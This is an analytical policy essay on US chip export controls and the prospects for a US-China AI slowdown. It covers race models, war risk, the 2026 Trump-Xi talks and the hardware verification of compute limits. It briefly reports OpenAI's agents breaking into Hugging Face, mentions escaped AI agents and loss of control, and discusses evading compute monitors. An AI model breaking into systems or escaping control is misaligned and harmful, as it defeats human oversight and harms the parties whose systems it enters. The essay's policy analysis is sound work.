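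In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the contest can take either form. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to pause or race. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both states by an amount C, which can be larger than anything they could gain by winning.

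Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and luck plays a small part. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82 percent of the time. If losing control is as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), the formulas give each state these payoffs:

| The state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

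Racing pays more in both columns, so both states race and get 0.28 when they could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is three times as bad as victory is good (C = 3), it becomes a trust dilemma:

| The state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Once C reaches about 1.6, each state wants to do whatever the other does. If C is above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing.

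Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger as greater, which would make the contest more like the one in the second table. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, issued the same year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend among governments is less steady than they suggest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

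The word "pause" is also misleading. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, so pausing means developing AI with every precaution. A moratorium would stop development altogether, and its payoffs could be quite different.

### What a restriction does to the payoffs

Roussel and colleagues don't discuss what export restrictions would do, but we can work it out from their formulas. Racing is worth 0.15 units of capability in the model. Suppose a restriction puts China 0.1 units behind. The United States would then join a mutual pause with C as low as 0.4, because it would probably win anyway. China would join only if C were at least 2.8, because a state that is behind has little chance of winning if it is careful, and so has more reason to gamble.

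The wider gap makes a mutual pause harder to achieve because both states must agree to it. When C = 2, two equal states face a trust dilemma and could agree to pause. But if the gap between them is 0.1, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would race in response.

If the gap is even larger, at 0.2, and C is 3, the United States pauses even though China races, because it is far enough ahead to win most of the time with full precautions. China would win about 38 percent of the time, so the chance of a disaster is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. A very strong restriction could therefore reduce the danger in this model, but it would substitute for an agreement rather than bring one about.

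A promise to share the benefits of AI would have the opposite effect. If the loser could expect 30 percent of the value of a safe victory (W = 0.7), China's threshold at a gap of 0.1 would fall from 2.8 to about 1.7, nearly where it stood when the states were equal. A restriction might therefore do little harm to the chances of an agreement if China believed it would share in what America built, but more if China took the restriction as a sign that it never would.

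### A danger too widely shared to deter anyone

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state will hold back if it fears disaster enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not hold back, no matter how bad the disaster would be. In Tan's model, each side chooses when to deploy artificial general intelligence, the first to deploy takes almost everything, and a failure ruins both sides.

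A simplified example shows why. Suppose success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first, the chance of ruin is 15 percent, and ruin means a loss of 1,000 for each side. A state that deploys first can expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65. If it waits and its rival deploys, it bears the same risk without the prize and can expect −150. It therefore does better by deploying, even though both sides would get zero, a better result, if neither deployed. Raising the loss from ruin to 10,000 doesn't help, because the advantage of going first is still 85. Tan calls the range of conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the harm from ruin grows. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the winner would still get the prize.

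The loss from ruin drops out of the comparison only because the rival is certain to deploy. If waiting gave an even chance that the rival would never deploy, and ruin counted as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss would be 750 from waiting and 1,415 from deploying, so a state would wait. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, who found that states can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice states face before a race begins, whereas Tan's starts with the race already under way. The models therefore differ mainly in whether one side's restraint can still change what the other does.

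Export restrictions could affect this in two ways. If China were clearly a year away from deploying, the United States could wait for most of that year without fear that China would go first. But one of Tan's two remedies is to share the prize, so that coming second is less of a calamity, and a policy of denying China advanced AI points the other way. (The second remedy, making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, would need a court that both governments obeyed.)

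### The danger of war

A race could lead to humans losing control of AI, and Rendall and colleagues argue that it would also make war more likely, because armed forces would automate more of their decisions and leave less time to think in a crisis. A state that was losing ground might even hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a nuclear launch.

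AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both believe they would win a war. And if one of them expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon, it might prefer to fight before that happened. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which a country relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

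*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues, in Roussel and colleagues' summary, that a race raises the risks of both great-power war and loss of control so much that the only sound strategy is for both sides to hold back. This makes the contest a trust dilemma. The more decisive a government thinks superintelligence will be, the more it wants to get there first, but the more reason its rival has to stop it by force.

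If export restrictions gave the United States a two-year lead, American officials might see it as a safety margin, while Chinese officials might see two years in which to act before it is too late. The risk of China acting would be greatest if Beijing believed both that superintelligence was close and that China could not catch up. The belief that superintelligence is close may not be widespread in China, since Chinese policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy.

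### Bargaining from strength

Supporters of the restrictions think they make an agreement more likely because a country that is falling behind has more to gain from one. If China can't match American labs, it gives up less of a chance of winning by agreeing to slow down than it would if it could, and the United States can offer it something in return, such as access to chips. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it says that democracies should use their lead to bargain with Beijing.

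Critics reply that the restrictions persuade Beijing that Washington wants to contain China, so any American safety proposal looks like another attempt at containment. The restrictions also give Chinese firms reason to hurry to stockpile chips before the next rule, and Beijing reason to build its own supply before the gap becomes permanent.

Washington has bargained with export restrictions before. In September 2025 it extended them to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Both sides then suspended their measures under a trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This supports the view that Beijing values having restrictions lifted. But the United States got rare earths in exchange, not safety commitments, and it can't trade the same concession twice.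 At their meeting in November 2026, Trump asked Xi to buy more American farm products.

China's behaviour in 2026 also suggests that finished chips are not the best thing to offer. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip Chinese firms are allowed to buy. Beijing seems to care more about preventing further restrictions. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that stopping the spiral of new controls was very important for China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking equipment, was probably "a pretty big red line".

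### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September. At a summit in Washington that month, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

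It is hard to credit the restrictions for this, because American policy was fairly loose at the time. Washington was licensing H200 sales, and Chinese labs could still rent better chips abroad. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and shared alarm over that explains the timing at least as well.

Trump's remarks after the summit weigh against the view that a strong position leads to an agreement. He said the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The argument for bargaining from strength is about what would get the weaker side to negotiate. But the stronger side also has to want an agreement, and Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not wanting much of an agreement.

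On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, The Straits Times reported. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

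The Commerce Department then issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. Yet Xi did not break off the talks on AI, and he received Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another leader. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This account is good evidence of the position Beijing wanted to present.

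Three results emerged from Shenzhen, all of them vague:

- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.
- Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.
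- The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even if both sides keep to it, the understanding limits how armies use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Trump also told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety.

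The Shenzhen meeting is evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that tighter restrictions make cooperation impossible. It is weaker evidence for the supporters' view, because China had agreed to the dialogue before the rule and gave up nothing afterwards that would slow its labs. Both leaders also had other reasons to be friendly, since Trump had just lost the midterm elections and Xi wanted to avoid worse restrictions.

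Trump seems to have thought that restrictions and diplomacy conflict. According to CNA, he put off tougher chip limits before the trip and said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Confusion in Washington may have hurt the chance of talks as much as the rule did. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because China saw the American government fighting internally and didn't know whom to talk to. For example, Bessent created the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, but his department also helped write the November rule, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports.

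### How American calls to slow down sound in China

Dario Amodei paired his call for pacing AI development with a demand for tighter chip controls, and Chinese critics dismissed the proposal as a Cold War script. Their reaction is understandable, because his plan would keep China behind throughout and ask it to trust that the United States was using the time to work on safety.

Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same when he argued that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

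China could still accept such an arrangement for some purposes. A warning about an escaped AI agent is useful to a country that is behind, and the leader gives up little by sending one. A limit on development is harder to agree on because it would keep the trailing country behind, perhaps just before AI becomes decisive. The incident channel is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would agree to a slowdown.

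### Checking an agreement by counting chips

In a trust dilemma, each side needs to know that the other is holding back, and chips are the most promising thing to check. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, that governments can deny access to advanced chips, and that the number of operations gives a rough measure of a model's capability. None of this is true of algorithms, which anyone can copy.

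Ansari rated 20 technical mechanisms for monitoring and limiting compute. Some already work. Cloud companies keep billing records of who used how many chips and for how long. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, though they can't easily show whether it is training AI or running, say, climate simulations. Software can identify AI training from a cluster's power use and data traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

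A treaty between rivals would need more than this, and the mechanisms it needs most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts operations and can't be altered unnoticed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. One design would spread 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, they would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

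Export restrictions make some parts of an agreement easier to verify. Enforcing them requires records of where chips go, and Nvidia's new location technology, which would help catch smugglers, could also help treaty inspectors. A few companies, most of them American or allied, make nearly all advanced chips, so governments could require them to build meters into the chips.

But the restrictions also encourage China to use chips that Americans can't count. There are no reliable records of smuggled chips. Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, and Washington can't order Huawei to install a meter. The rented chips in Malaysia and Indonesia were probably the part of China's compute most visible to outsiders, since foreign companies owned the buildings and kept the billing records. The November rule may drive some of that work back to data centres in China.

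The uncounted chips could be enough to break an agreement. Based on Epoch AI's rough estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 would take about 40,000 H100s a year, and Huawei is expected to produce chips with more than twenty times that much computing power in 2026 alone. Inspectors could probably find a data centre large enough for such a training run from its electricity use and heat, but they would struggle to prove what it was doing without access to the site.

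### Trading access for limits

Several proposals combine chip controls with an international agreement. Belfield, whom Ansari cites, suggests an international AI agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and keep access to civilian nuclear technology. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button". Governments would register chips, which would stop working after a permitted number of operations. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty in which the parties verify each other's compliance.

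A more modest first step would be to let Chinese labs rent chips from American cloud companies, as in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario. This would need no new hardware, but it would let Washington check what Chinese labs were training without letting Beijing check on OpenAI or Google. Beijing would also have to accept relying on American suppliers after years of trying to end that reliance.

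The two sides would also have to agree on a limit. If the United States has six times as much compute as China and both cut theirs by half, the ratio stays at six to one, and China gives up its chance to catch up. If they accept the same maximum for any training run, and set it at what China can manage now, only the United States has to slow down at first. Any compromise between these two proposals would require the United States to give up part of the lead that the restrictions were meant to create.

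A fixed limit on compute would also weaken each year as labs found more efficient methods. The limit would have to fall over time, and the parties would have to agree on how fast methods were improving, which their labs have strong reasons to hide.

Tan adds that verification can slow a race during development but makes its last stage less stable. Once both sides are close to decisive AI, either could break the agreement and try to finish before the other reacts. Tan again proposes sharing the prize, so that a side gains less by breaking the agreement.

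China would also have to believe that American concessions will last, which is hard after Washington's reversals on the H20. Trump told Fox News that he might permit sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If Congress writes the restrictions into law, they will be harder to lift, so a president will have less to offer. Beijing seems to want fewer limits on chipmaking equipment most of all, but that concession would help China make more of the chips that American inspectors can't count.
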